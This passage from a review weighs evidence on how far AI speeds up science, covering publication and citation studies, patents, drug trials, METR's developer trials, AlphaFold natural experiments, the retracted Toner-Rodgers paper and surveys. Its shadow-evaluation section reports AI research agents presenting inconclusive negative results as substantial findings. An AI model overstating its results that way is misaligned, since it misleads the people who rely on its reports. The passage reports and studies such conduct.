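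Other evidence on topics is mixed. Castro-Torres and colleagues studied 227 million works from 1960 to 2024 in 46 fields and also found that AI papers were concentrated on fewer topics. In most fields, the five most common topics made up a share of AI papers about 20 percentage points higher than their share of other papers. Bekkerman and colleagues measured how similar all papers in a discipline were to one another each year. Diversity stayed flat in mathematics and physics, and in computer science it had been falling since well before 2022. It seemed to drop faster in biomedicine after 2022, but most of the drop disappeared when the team removed 105 stock phrases, such as those about licences and contributor roles. AI papers are still a small minority in most fields, so they can be narrower than other papers without having narrowed science as a whole so far.

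### How much of this could language models have caused?

Language models can explain little of what Hao and colleagues found. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so only 27 of the 543 months in the data came after language models became widespread. Those months contain a disproportionate share of the AI papers because AI use was growing, but most of the methods in the study are older than ChatGPT. The most common include support vector machines, which sort data into classes, and principal component analysis, a statistical technique from 1901 that Castro-Torres and colleagues do not count as AI.

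The classifier also identifies AI use from mentions in titles and abstracts, so a chemist who used a chatbot to write code or draft a paper would usually count as a non-user. The result on careers excludes language models almost completely, because the team left out every scientist still publishing after 2022. Hao and colleagues found similar patterns in papers from 2023 onwards, but they call that analysis preliminary.

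### Do productive scientists adopt AI first?

Ambitious scientists with large grants may be both more productive and quicker to try new methods, so a threefold difference in output between AI users and other scientists does not mean that AI triples a scientist's output.

The definition of an AI user can also create a difference in output by itself. In their analysis of careers, Hao and colleagues classify scientists as AI users if they have published at least one AI paper. Suppose that each paper has a 0.75% chance of using AI, whoever writes it. A scientist with five papers then has about a 4% chance of being classified as an AI user, and one with 50 papers has a 31% chance. The AI users would have published far more papers than the rest even if AI had no effect on anyone's output.

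Hao and colleagues answer part of this objection by comparing scientists whose early careers were similar. The AI users still published more and received more citations, so the team infers that AI itself contributes to the difference. But if one of two scientists with the same five-year record then joins a well-funded laboratory that happens to use AI, the laboratory's money could explain why their later records differ. The team acknowledges that it cannot fully establish cause and effect.

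### Language models and the number of papers

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, followed the same authors over time using 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from three repositories, dated January 2018 to June 2024. They dated each author's adoption of language models to their first abstract that a detector flagged after ChatGPT came out.

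The analysis compares each author with the same person's earlier record (author fixed effects), so lasting differences in talent cancel out. It also compares adopters with similar authors whose abstracts the detector never flagged. After adoption, output was 36.2% higher on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), 52.9% higher on bioRxiv (biology) and 59.8% higher on SSRN (social sciences). The rise was 43% to 89% for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, and 24% to 46% for those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. This fits the idea that language models mostly save time on writing in English.

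Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) showed in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* that this way of dating adoption can make output appear to rise when it hasn't. Suppose an author posts an average of one paper a month, at random times, and a detector flags 20% of papers at random. The month before the first flag can't contain a flagged paper. Months with more papers are less likely to have none flagged, so the month before "adoption" contains only 0.8 papers on average. Later months average one paper, so output seems to have risen by 25%.

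Renault and colleagues then tested this on real preprints. With a detector like the original one, output seemed to rise by about 43%. It seemed to rise by about 45% when they flagged every abstract that contained "data", "paper" or "find", and by about 35% when they flagged abstracts at random. Even in data from before ChatGPT existed, the AI detector produced an apparent rise of about 12%. They argue that a rise after the first flag is not evidence that language models affect output, though they don't claim that the models have no effect.

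Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, accept that the distortion is real but calculate that it explains only part of the rise. They replied with several comparisons that remove it or allow for it:

| Comparison | Higher output among adopters |
|---|---|
| Original estimate for arXiv | 36% |
| Excess over random flags that fire as often as the detector | 13–20% |
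| Authors flagged in 2023: first half of 2024 against first half of 2022 | 17–25% |
| Control group that includes authors who adopt later | 7% |

The ranges come from looser and stricter versions of the detector. When the team ran the last two comparisons on data from before ChatGPT, they found no clear rise, so the dating problem probably doesn't explain these results. The 7% is a deliberately conservative estimate, because some members of the control group soon start using language models too. The comparison between 2022 and 2024 has no control group, so the 17–25% would include the effect of anything else that raised output over those two years.

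None of these comparisons shows that language models caused the extra papers. A researcher with three projects to finish may turn to a chatbot because there is so much to write. Author fixed effects don't solve this problem, because a researcher's workload changes over time. Kusumegi and colleagues say that none of their estimates is causal.

*GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025), by Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch, uses a similar method to study published papers in the social and behavioural sciences, and also infers AI adoption from the text. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a review of this literature, reports that their matched comparisons link adoption with 15% more papers in 2023 and 36% more in 2024. Part of the increase between the two years may reflect the time journals take to publish. The review concludes that nobody yet knows how much of the link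 between language models and output is causal.

### More papers, or more results?

An author can also publish more papers without producing more research. If five colleagues who each write one paper a year alone start putting all five names on every paper, each will have five papers a year, but the group will still produce five. Dividing the credit for each paper by its number of authors removes this effect.

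Brand made this correction for arXiv in *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026). Among authors who had posted a paper before 2020, the number of papers with their name on them rose markedly, but output per author was roughly flat when Brand divided the credit among co-authors. Team growth is unlikely to explain the gap that Hao and colleagues found, though, because the AI papers in their study had smaller teams than the others.

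Brand also looked for signs that individual papers had more content. In about 70,000 full texts, the number of figures, tables and theorems per paper did not rise noticeably after 2022, and the share of papers linking to computer code grew no faster than before. These are weak measures of content, since an author can present one finding in two figures or split one theorem into three lemmas.

Brand's most original test looked for mistakes in proofs. If mathematicians were checking their drafts with AI, newer papers should contain fewer errors that AI can catch. Brand had GPT-5.4 review 4,800 proofs, and if anything the error rate was higher in 2025 than in earlier years. Some of the errors were simple algebra slips. GPT-5.4 may misjudge individual proofs, but this matters less when comparing years, provided it is equally unreliable for all of them.

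The total number of papers gives only slightly stronger evidence of acceleration. Brand found that arXiv's AI category had more than quadrupled in recent years, but growth elsewhere had picked up only a little. Bekkerman and colleagues found that the number of computer science and physics papers seemed to grow faster after 2022. The number of biomedical papers jumped in 2023, but that followed a slump in 2022 that the team attributes to the pandemic.

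These results are compatible with those of Kusumegi and colleagues. If 30% of authors adopted language models and each produced 7% more papers, average output would rise by about 2%, which would be hard to see on a graph of all authors. Brand's and Bekkerman's data also end in 2025, before the sharp rise in acknowledged AI use in mathematics.

### What citations measure

Citations may measure progress better than the number of papers does, because other scientists decide whether to cite a result. Hao and colleagues found that AI papers receive 98.7% more citations per year than other papers. Castro-Torres and colleagues found that in nearly every field, papers using AI were more likely to be cited at least once within three years.

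But papers also get more citations when their topic is fashionable. In a fast-growing field, there are many new papers to cite each older one, so the average paper collects citations quickly whatever its quality. Castro-Torres and colleagues found that the share of papers using AI at least quadrupled between 2005 and 2024 in nearly every field. Citations are also very unequal. The top 22% of AI papers receive 80% of the citations, so the average is a poor measure of what AI did for a typical paper.

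In some fields, journals retract papers that use AI more often than other papers. Castro-Torres and colleagues estimate that journals retract 0.92 of every 1,000 dentistry papers that use AI, compared with 0.44 of those that use other methods. In education, the rate for AI papers reaches 12.3 per 1,000. But AI papers have the highest retraction rate in only four of the 17 fields of physical science and engineering, possibly because researchers in those fields understand the methods better, since many of them develop AI themselves. Retraction rates also depend on how closely anyone checks the papers, but a method that raises both citations and retractions is not simply making papers better.

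The evidence on quality is also divided for language models. Kusumegi and colleagues measured how complex the writing was in each preprint and checked whether a journal or conference later published it. Complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference. Language models can make a weak paper sound like a strong one, so reviewers can no longer use good prose as a sign of careful work.

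Filimonovic and colleagues found no such decline among published papers. By 2025, adopters were publishing roughly 0.46 more papers per year, and the average standing of their journals had risen by about 1%. Peer review may explain the difference, since it removes some of the weak papers that appear as preprints. If so, some of the extra output from AI takes up reviewers' time without contributing to scientific progress.

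### Patents and the human inventor

A patent is supposed to describe something new and useful, so patents seem closer to practical progress than papers. But most counts of "AI patents" cover inventions that contain AI, not inventions that AI helped to make. The US Patent and Trademark Office's Artificial Intelligence Patent Dataset, for example, uses machine learning to find patents that involve any of eight technologies, including computer vision, speech and AI hardware. It can include a speech recogniser that engineers designed without AI, and leave out a drug molecule that an AI system designed.

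Researchers can look for AI-assisted inventions by searching patents for statements that the inventors used AI, or by linking patents to scientific papers that describe an AI method. They can also compare companies that use AI with similar companies that don't. Traces of machine-written text are of little help, because a patent attorney may use a language model to draft an application for an invention made without AI.

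US law makes the search harder by recognising only human inventors. In 2019 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler filed two applications, for a food container and a flashing emergency light, that named an AI system called DABUS as the sole inventor. The patent office refused them. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the federal appeals court for patent cases agreed, because the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", which the court took to mean a human being. The court did not decide whether people can patent inventions they make with AI's help.

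The US patent office issued guidance in February 2024 that allowed patents on AI-assisted inventions if at least one person had contributed significantly to every claim, the numbered statements that define what a patent protects. Examiners judged significance using a test that courts had developed for deciding whether several people were joint inventors.

In November 2025 the office replaced this guidance. The new version treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment or research databases, even when they generate ideas. The joint-inventor test now applies only when two or more people are involved. A person working alone with AI must meet the traditional standard of conception, which requires that they formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete invention.

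This standard is hard to apply to a chemist who asks an AI system for a molecule that blocks a certain protein and receives one that works. The chemist understood the goal and can recognise the answer, but did not think of the structure. A court may have to decide whether that counts as conception.

The rule gives applicants a reason not to mention AI's part, because a detailed account of how the AI system came up with the idea could help a competitor attack the patent later. The office normally presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors, and the form has no place to say what AI did. Two patents can therefore look the same even if AI did 5% of the inventive work in one and 95% in the other.

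Patent records may miss some AI inventions, because a company that doubts whether any human conceived an invention can keep it secret. Patent rules also differ between countries. South Africa granted a patent in 2021 that named the AI system DABUS as inventor, but its patent office doesn't examine whether an invention deserves a patent. A worldwide count of patents with AI inventors would therefore measure differences in law and procedure rather than what AI invented.

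### Drug candidates

Drug trials avoid some of these problems, because they test whether an invention works. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) found that 75 molecules from biotechnology companies built around AI had entered trials since 2015. Of the 24 that had completed phase I, which mainly tests safety, 21 succeeded. This is almost 90%, well above the industry's historical average. Of the ten that had completed phase II, which tests whether a drug helps patients, four succeeded, which is about average.

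The phase I result suggests that AI is good at finding molecules the body tolerates. It could also mean that these companies chose well-understood biological targets, for which safe molecules are easier to find. Ten phase II trials are too few for a firm conclusion. Four of them succeeded, but the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%.

The count also depends on what "AI-discovered" means, as three drugs show:

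- Rentosertib is a treatment for a lung disease, idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. The company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein to attack and to design the molecule. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, published in 2025, average lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20 on placebo.
- Zasocitinib is a psoriasis drug that succeeded in phase III trials in 2025. Its developers relied heavily on software that simulates the physics of molecules, which some lists count as AI and others do not.
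- Baricitinib was already an arthritis drug when the company BenevolentAI used its software to identify it as a possible treatment for COVID-19 in early 2020. US regulators approved that use in 2022.

A strict definition would include only rentosertib, while a broad one would include all three and mean that there was an approved AI drug in 2022. Jayatunga and colleagues also selected molecules by company, so their count can miss drugs from large pharmaceutical firms that use AI alongside many other methods.

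Even a perfect count would not measure AI's counterfactual contribution. Trials are expensive, and a company that can afford to test three molecules will test three with or without AI. AI then adds only the difference between its candidates and the ones the company would otherwise have chosen. Trials are also so slow that most molecules in the 2024 count predate today's AI agents, and many drugs that agents help design in 2026 will not have phase III results until the 2030s.

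## Trials and natural experiments

Counts of papers, patents and drug candidates don't show what the same people would have produced without AI. If a chemist solves a problem in ten days with AI, we don't know whether it would have taken her eight days or eighty without it. Comparing her with a colleague who chose not to use AI may not tell us, because the two may differ in other ways.

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign access to AI by person or by task, so access can't depend on how talented or busy anyone is. With enough people or tasks, the two groups are alike on average in everything except access to AI, including things nobody thought to measure. The group without AI then shows how the other group would have done without it, so the difference between their average results is AI's counterfactual contribution to that work. With few people or tasks, the groups can still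 differ by luck, so researchers report a confidence interval, a range of effects that fit the data reasonably well.

Researchers often can't assign access to AI at random, so they look for a natural experiment in which AI reached some people or topics and not others for reasons unrelated to how their work was going. The usual method, difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed. Suppose the number of papers rises by 34% on topics that AI reached and by 10% on topics it didn't. The estimated effect of AI is a 22% increase, because 1.34/1.10 is about 1.22. This calculation assumes that the two groups would have grown at the same rate without AI. Researchers can check whether they grew at the same rate before AI arrived, but not whether they would have continued to without it.

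### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. METR recruited 16 experienced developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the average project had 1.1 million lines of code.

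Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether the developer could use AI for that task. The 246 tasks took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool, or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including changes that reviewers asked for.

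Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, a speed uplift of about 0.84. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%, so people can be wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. Among outside experts, economists predicted a time saving of 39% and machine learning researchers predicted 38%.

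This trial differed from earlier ones in fixing the list of tasks before the coin toss. Other studies of real programming work found gains of 14% to 51%, but they counted lines of code, saved changes or pull requests. AI can raise all of these without more work getting done, for example by writing longer code or splitting one change into three. An earlier laboratory experiment found that AI made programmers 56% faster, but their task was to build a very basic web server, and a model's training data probably contains many of those.

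Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear answer on the other ten. They don't claim that AI slows programmers down in general. These developers knew their code very well, their projects had strict standards, and only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. The trial is now mainly of historical interest as a measurement of AI, because both models are far behind current ones. Its method is still one of the best available for measuring how much AI speeds up work on a fixed list of tasks.

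### The disappearing control group

METR started a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. METR (2026) reports data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. In the table, a minus sign means AI saved time.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
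| Follow-up, new (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The point estimates suggest that the returning developers went from losing time with AI to saving time in less than a year, but both confidence intervals in the follow-up include zero. METR thinks the follow-up estimates are unreliable and probably understate how much time AI saves.

The main problem was that people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some developers refused to join because they would have had to do half of their tasks without it. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put more people off.

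Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can greatly change the measured time saving. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take two hours by hand and 1.9 hours with AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand and two hours with AI. AI would cut the total from 56 hours to about 19, a saving of 66%. If the developer withheld the two long tasks from the trial, the measured saving would be 5%.

Developers who ran several AI agents at once also had trouble reporting their time, because they worked on something else while an agent was busy. Someone who supervises three agents for an hour and records an hour for each task seems to have worked three hours, which makes work with AI look slower than it is. METR concluded from conversations with participants that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but called its data "only very weak evidence" of the size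 of the increase.

These problems get worse as the tools improve. If AI saves a tenth of the time on a task, few people mind doing without it. If it makes the work ten times faster, a participant assigned to work without it spends two working weeks on what could have taken a day. The people and tasks that AI speeds up most drop out first, so a trial is most likely to miss AI's effect when that effect is large. Scientists who rely on AI for their analyses or proofs would have the same reasons to refuse to take part.

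Each remedy has a drawback. METR suggests running shorter experiments with higher pay, or having researchers set the tasks again, though such tasks are less like real work. It could also assign each person, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. This would stop participants from holding back the tasks they hope to use AI on, but more of them might refuse to join, and the estimate would be less precise. A trial could instead compare the newest model with the one before it, since few people would object to using last year's tool, but this would measure only the latest improvement. Multiplying the improvements from many such trials would give the total only if people kept doing the same tasks throughout, and they don't.

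### Shadow evaluations

Comparing people with AI systems that work alone doesn't require anyone to give up a tool. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduced one such comparison, called a shadow evaluation. Researchers give an agent the main question of a good paper that is not yet public. That paper's authors then grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

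They tried this in 2026 with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model receives data unlike its training data. For each paper's question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage, additional computing power for experiments and full internet access.

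The authors gave the two resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering without help, and their initial ideas were close to the authors'. But they tested these ideas on small handmade or synthetic datasets and presented inconclusive negative results as substantial findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They asked AI reviewers for criticism dozens of times and never got a recommendation to accept, but they added caveats instead of changing the research. They also left more than half of the $3,000 unspent and exceeded the conference's length limit.

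Kirgis and colleagues designed the method as an alternative to submitting AI-written papers for blind peer review, which several AI developers have done. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they reached different verdicts on roughly one paper in four, and a second round of reviewing would have turned down around half of those that got in. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the acceptances.

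Shadow evaluations have their own biases. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The comparison also favours people, because both questions came from projects that people had already turned into a finished paper, and nobody recorded how many human projects on similar questions had failed. Two papers are also a very small sample. Repeating one evaluation with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all of the same failures, so they weren't specific to one model, but AI companies have since released stronger models.

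An agent that gets a failing grade might still save the authors weeks by doing all the engineering, even if it can't tell when a result is good enough to publish. The evaluation is therefore weak evidence about uplift. It is better evidence that the bottlenecks in mid-2026 were designing convincing tests and abandoning approaches that don't work.

### Automated researchers and human ideas

AI did much better in a study that gave it a score to improve. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), based on work done mainly at Anthropic, covered ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. For each one, five AI agents had up to 48 hours to find a training method to reduce it in a small model. They could read the literature, share results and try again after every score.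 Each attempt took about half an hour of training on a single chip.

The score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that a method closed:

share closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

A method that raises a model's score from 60 to 80 out of 100 has closed half of the gap. The agents had to raise scores on three to five tests at once, and a method failed if it made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

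For the comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the ten behaviours. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the team implemented and scored in the same way. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. It also improved the models on tests the agents had never seen.

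Chen and colleagues decline, with good reason, to call this a direct comparison. The researchers never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents revised theirs for up to two days. The winning AI method was also the best of roughly 150, and because scores vary by chance, its score is likely to be a lucky one. Luck also affects the highest human score, but less so, because there were only about four human ideas for each behaviour. The study is better evidence about cost. The computing to run the model cost about $4 an hour per agent, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

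A second experiment in the same paper comes closer to a proper trial. The team started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 otherwise identical runs. Having a person choose the starting point made no measurable difference to how well the runs did. Both sets still drew on human ideas, because every agent began with a survey of the published literature. For the tendency to agree with users, 98% of the agents' methods built on an approach that people had published in 2023. People had also chosen the ten behaviours and built the tests.

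The shadow evaluations and the alignment study used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, in the same summer. The model failed at two questions that had no score and beat experienced researchers at seven that had one. Feedback probably explains much of the difference. An agent that gets a reliable number every half hour doesn't need to judge whether an approach is promising, because it can try 150 of them. How far such results generalise depends heavily on how much of AI research resembles the scored problems.

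### AlphaFold as a natural experiment

Software and AI research produce results unusually quickly. For laboratory science, the best evidence on AI concerns AlphaFold 2. Determining a protein structure experimentally can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. In July 2021, Google DeepMind released its first 365,000 or so predicted structures free online. Few structural biologists had expected predictions this good, so most couldn't have planned their earlier research around them. NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* calls the release one of the "most discrete and well-defined AI shocks" in any scientific field.

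Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, noticed that scientists learned much more from the release about some proteins than about others. The comparison group is the roughly 8% of the 546,646 proteins in their sample that already had a structure from experiments, so a prediction added little. The other 92% got a structure for the first time and are the treatment group. The outcome is the number of papers published about each protein between 2017 and 2024, excluding papers that report a structure.

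Before AlphaFold's release, proteins with known structures had 9 to 18 times as many papers each as those without, because scientists had concentrated on the important ones. Hill and Stein therefore compared growth rates. Research on the two groups grew at similar rates until 2020. Afterwards, research on the newly predicted proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to the others, and by 35% to 40% by 2024. Papers about these proteins were also about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold, which supports the idea that it caused the increase.

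A relative rise can occur even if scientists write no more papers in total. Suppose they write 1,000 papers a year on proteins with known structures and 500 on the rest, and then 70 papers move from the first group to the second. The first group falls by 7% to 930 and the second rises by 14% to 570. The estimated effect would be a rise of about 23% (1.14/0.93), although the total is still 1,500. Hill and Stein describe their result as a shift in the direction of research, and it doesn't measure how much faster protein science moved.

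They also made a cleaner comparison among very short proteins, where a small difference in length decided which ones got a predicted structure, because AlphaFold made no predictions for proteins with fewer than 15 amino acids. Research rose far more on the proteins with predictions than on those without. But the data were so sparse that the estimated increase for 2024 could be anywhere from twofold to 200-fold.

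Two of their results are null. Structural biologists kept solving structures by experiment at almost the same rate after AlphaFold could predict them, but they used its predictions to help with difficult experiments. In X-ray crystallography, the most common technique, researchers work faster if they can start from the known structure of a similar protein. When no similar structure existed, more than half of those using this shortcut eventually started from an AlphaFold prediction instead.

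The other null result is that scientists did not test more potential drug molecules on the newly predicted proteins than on the others. Hill and Stein suggest that a structure is not enough to start looking for a drug, because researchers also need to know what the protein does and how it is involved in a disease. That would be the kind of bottleneck that economic models predict. However, the estimate is noisy and companies leave many of their experiments unpublished, so the study could have missed an increase.

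### Did AlphaFold broaden research or narrow it?

Other studies of AlphaFold disagree about its effect on experiments. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) compared proteins that AlphaFold predicts with confidence to proteins that it predicts poorly. New experimental structures rose by 41% for a fully covered protein relative to one with no usable prediction, and follow-up structures of proteins that biologists had already studied rose by 64%. These figures exaggerate the typical effect, because AlphaFold predicts most proteins well and very few have no coverage. Between the best-covered and worst-covered quarters of proteins, the differences were 14% and 21%.

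First structures of new proteins fell by an estimated 31%, but Mohnen and Gans also found a fall when they repeated the analysis as if AlphaFold had come out in 2016, so part of the decline had started earlier. The first structures that biologists produced tended to be of proteins similar to ones they already knew, which suggests that AlphaFold drew experimenters towards more familiar proteins.

Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the same archive of structures. They counted a structure as novel if nobody had previously worked on a closely similar protein. The share of novel structures had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year but stopped falling after AlphaFold's release. By late 2024 it was 4.4 points above the old trend. The change was concentrated in papers that cite AlphaFold and in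 proteins whose structures it predicts with confidence.

The two studies use different baselines. Sun and colleagues compare structural biology with its own past, so their estimate includes the effects of anything else that changed around 2021. Cryo-electron microscopy, another way of determining structures, was improving quickly then and made some difficult proteins accessible. The link with citations is weak evidence against this explanation, because someone working on an unfamiliar protein needs a prediction more, and so has more reason to cite AlphaFold, whatever led them to the protein. Mohnen and Gans compare proteins in the same years and allow for earlier work with cryo-electron microscopy. But AlphaFold predicts some proteins better because they have many known relatives, and research on those proteins might have developed differently even without AlphaFold.

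Findings are more consistent for the scientists who use structures than for those who produce them. Sun and colleagues studied biomedical papers that draw on structural information, using other papers about genes as a comparison group. By 2025, the share of these structure-based papers that studied genes with no experimental structure was about five percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. This fits Hill and Stein's finding of more papers on newly predicted proteins.

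The fourth study, *AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025), compares researchers whose papers build on AlphaFold with others in structural biology. The AlphaFold users submitted experimental structures at a rate 45% to 49% higher, but their publications rose by only 2.5% for individual researchers and 5.1% for laboratories.

Scientists decide whether to use AlphaFold, so these differences may partly reflect which scientists choose it. The study therefore also compares AlphaFold users with people who took up other important new methods at about the same time. Both groups' publications rose by similar amounts, so AlphaFold users' small gain in publications may come from adopting any good new method, or from being the sort of scientist who does. Only the rise in structures was clearly larger for AlphaFold users. The Innovation Growth Lab carried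 out the study with support from Google DeepMind, which made AlphaFold, but describes its assessment as independent.

| Study | Treatment group | Comparison | What rose | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill and Stein | Proteins without an experimental structure | Proteins with one | Papers about them, by 16–25% | Early drug research |
| Mohnen and Gans | Proteins that AlphaFold predicts well | Proteins that it predicts poorly | New structures, by 41% | First structures of new proteins |
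| Sun and colleagues | Structural biology after the release | Its earlier trend | Share of novel structures, 4.4 points above trend | Quality of structures, allowing for the quality of the initial data |
| Ampudia Vicente and Richardson | Researchers who build on AlphaFold | Others in the field | Structures submitted, by 45–49% | Publications, beyond the gain from other new methods |

Estimates of how much AlphaFold sped up structural biology include 2.5%, 41% and almost nothing. They measure different things, and the largest come from comparing parts of the field with each other. Hill and Stein found that the field's total output of experimental structures barely changed.

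### The Toner-Rodgers paper

A November 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), seemed to offer a randomised trial of AI on a large number of working scientists, which all of these studies lack. It described how a large American company had given an AI tool to 1,018 scientists who develop new materials. The scientists specified the properties they wanted and the tool suggested recipes. According to the paper, those with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and their work led to 17% more product prototypes.

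The paper's explanation for these results was that AI took over much of the work of coming up with ideas, and the best scientists gained most because they were better at judging which suggestions to pursue. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two leading economists of technology, praised the paper. Dugan and Lahart report in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* that a witness cited it to Congress the month it came out. Stanford University's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* reports that the European Central Bank and the Congressional Research Service also referred to it.

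In January 2025 Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, wrote to Acemoglu and Autor with doubts. He thought the technology sounded too good for the date the company had supposedly introduced it, and wondered why the company would keep quiet about such a valuable tool. The two economists took their concerns to MIT. In May MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data", and asked for the paper's withdrawal.

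Toner-Rodgers had by then left MIT. In a message to other students, he said that the data were real and that he had faked only the agreement to use them. The two companies that best fit the paper's description, 3M and Corning, told Dugan and Lahart that they had not run such an experiment or shared data with him. The number of research teams in the study also fell from 421 to 221 between two drafts.

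Specialists could have spotted some of the problems from the text. The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, by a writer trained in materials science, points out that the paper used one measure of novelty for metals, polymers and other materials that scientists can't compare so simply. Every result was also clear and statistically significant, which is rare in a trial this complicated. METR's trials, by contrast, have wide confidence intervals, awkward findings and data that anyone can download.

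The paper spread so widely partly because economists had almost no other estimate of AI's effect on invention inside a company. METR randomised access to AI but studied programming tasks, and the AlphaFold studies measured real science without random assignment. Acemoglu and Autor said they went public because the paper was affecting "discussions and projections about the effects of AI on science". Forecasts and reviews that used the 44% figure need a new source for it, but no trial of comparable size can provide one yet.

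### From tasks and laboratories to a whole field

Even a genuine trial on 1,018 scientists would not have measured a field's progress multiplier. Trials and natural experiments estimate AI's effect on a task, a laboratory or a group of research topics, always by comparing it with others that don't use AI. There is no second copy of a whole field to compare it with. Adding up the smaller effects doesn't give the effect on the field, even ignoring bottlenecks.

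Competition is one reason a sound trial can overstate how much AI adds to total progress. Suppose 100 laboratories are looking for the same 20 disease genes, and a funder gives AI to 50 of them at random. The laboratories with AI find 15 of the genes and the others find five, a threefold difference. But there were only 20 genes to find, and the 100 laboratories might have found them all without AI a few months later. Most of the AI laboratories' extra discoveries were ones the others would otherwise have made. Giving AI to all 100 would bring the discoveries forward by those few months but would not triple their number.

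Shared knowledge distorts the result in the other direction. If the laboratories with AI publish a better method and the others copy it, both groups improve and the trial underestimates AI's effect. This error can also affect the AlphaFold studies. A scientist studying a protein with a known structure may still use AlphaFold's predictions for the molecules that interact with it. Hill and Stein's method would treat any resulting papers as growth that would have happened without AlphaFold, and subtract them.

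Comparing larger units would reduce both problems. If one field got AI three years before another, competition and copying would mostly stay inside each field. But there are only a few dozen fields, they differ in many other ways, and general-purpose language models reached nearly all of them at once. A government or funder could in principle stagger access to an expensive new tool, field by field, but scientists in the fields that had to wait would object for the same reason that the developers in METR's study did.

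These methods are also limited by how long AI's effects take to appear. METR could measure tasks of about two hours within a few months, but AlphaFold's effect on papers was still growing three years after its release, and no effect on drug research had appeared.

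## Surveys of researchers' own estimates

Asking researchers how much AI helps them takes less time than running a trial, and nobody has to give up AI to take part. METR points out that surveys are also cheap and that AI companies can easily run them on their own staff. Surveys can cover things that logs don't record. A usage log may show that a researcher spent an hour with Claude, but not what she would have done without it. Anthropic's data similarly didn't show Claude's effects outside people's sessions with it, so the company began surveying users in April 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

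Researchers may not know what they would have done without AI. In METR's 2025 trial, developers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. That trial is the only study METR knows of that measured both perceived and actual gains in the same people. Published surveys have generally found larger gains than experiments have, but most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys from 2025 or later, so better models could explain part of the difference.

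### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. It found them through the code-sharing site GitHub, university and conference directories, the social network X, and its staff and their contacts. It paid about 70% of them an average of $200. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part. Those who did may have thought about AI more than their colleagues or held unusual views on it, so the results may not represent technical workers in general.

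One question asked how much longer respondents' work would have taken without AI. Three others asked about value, meaning whatever the respondents, their team or their leadership would find valuable:

- How many months would it have taken you, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
- How many copies of you, without AI, would your team need to replace you?
- What fraction of the value of your work would you have produced without AI?

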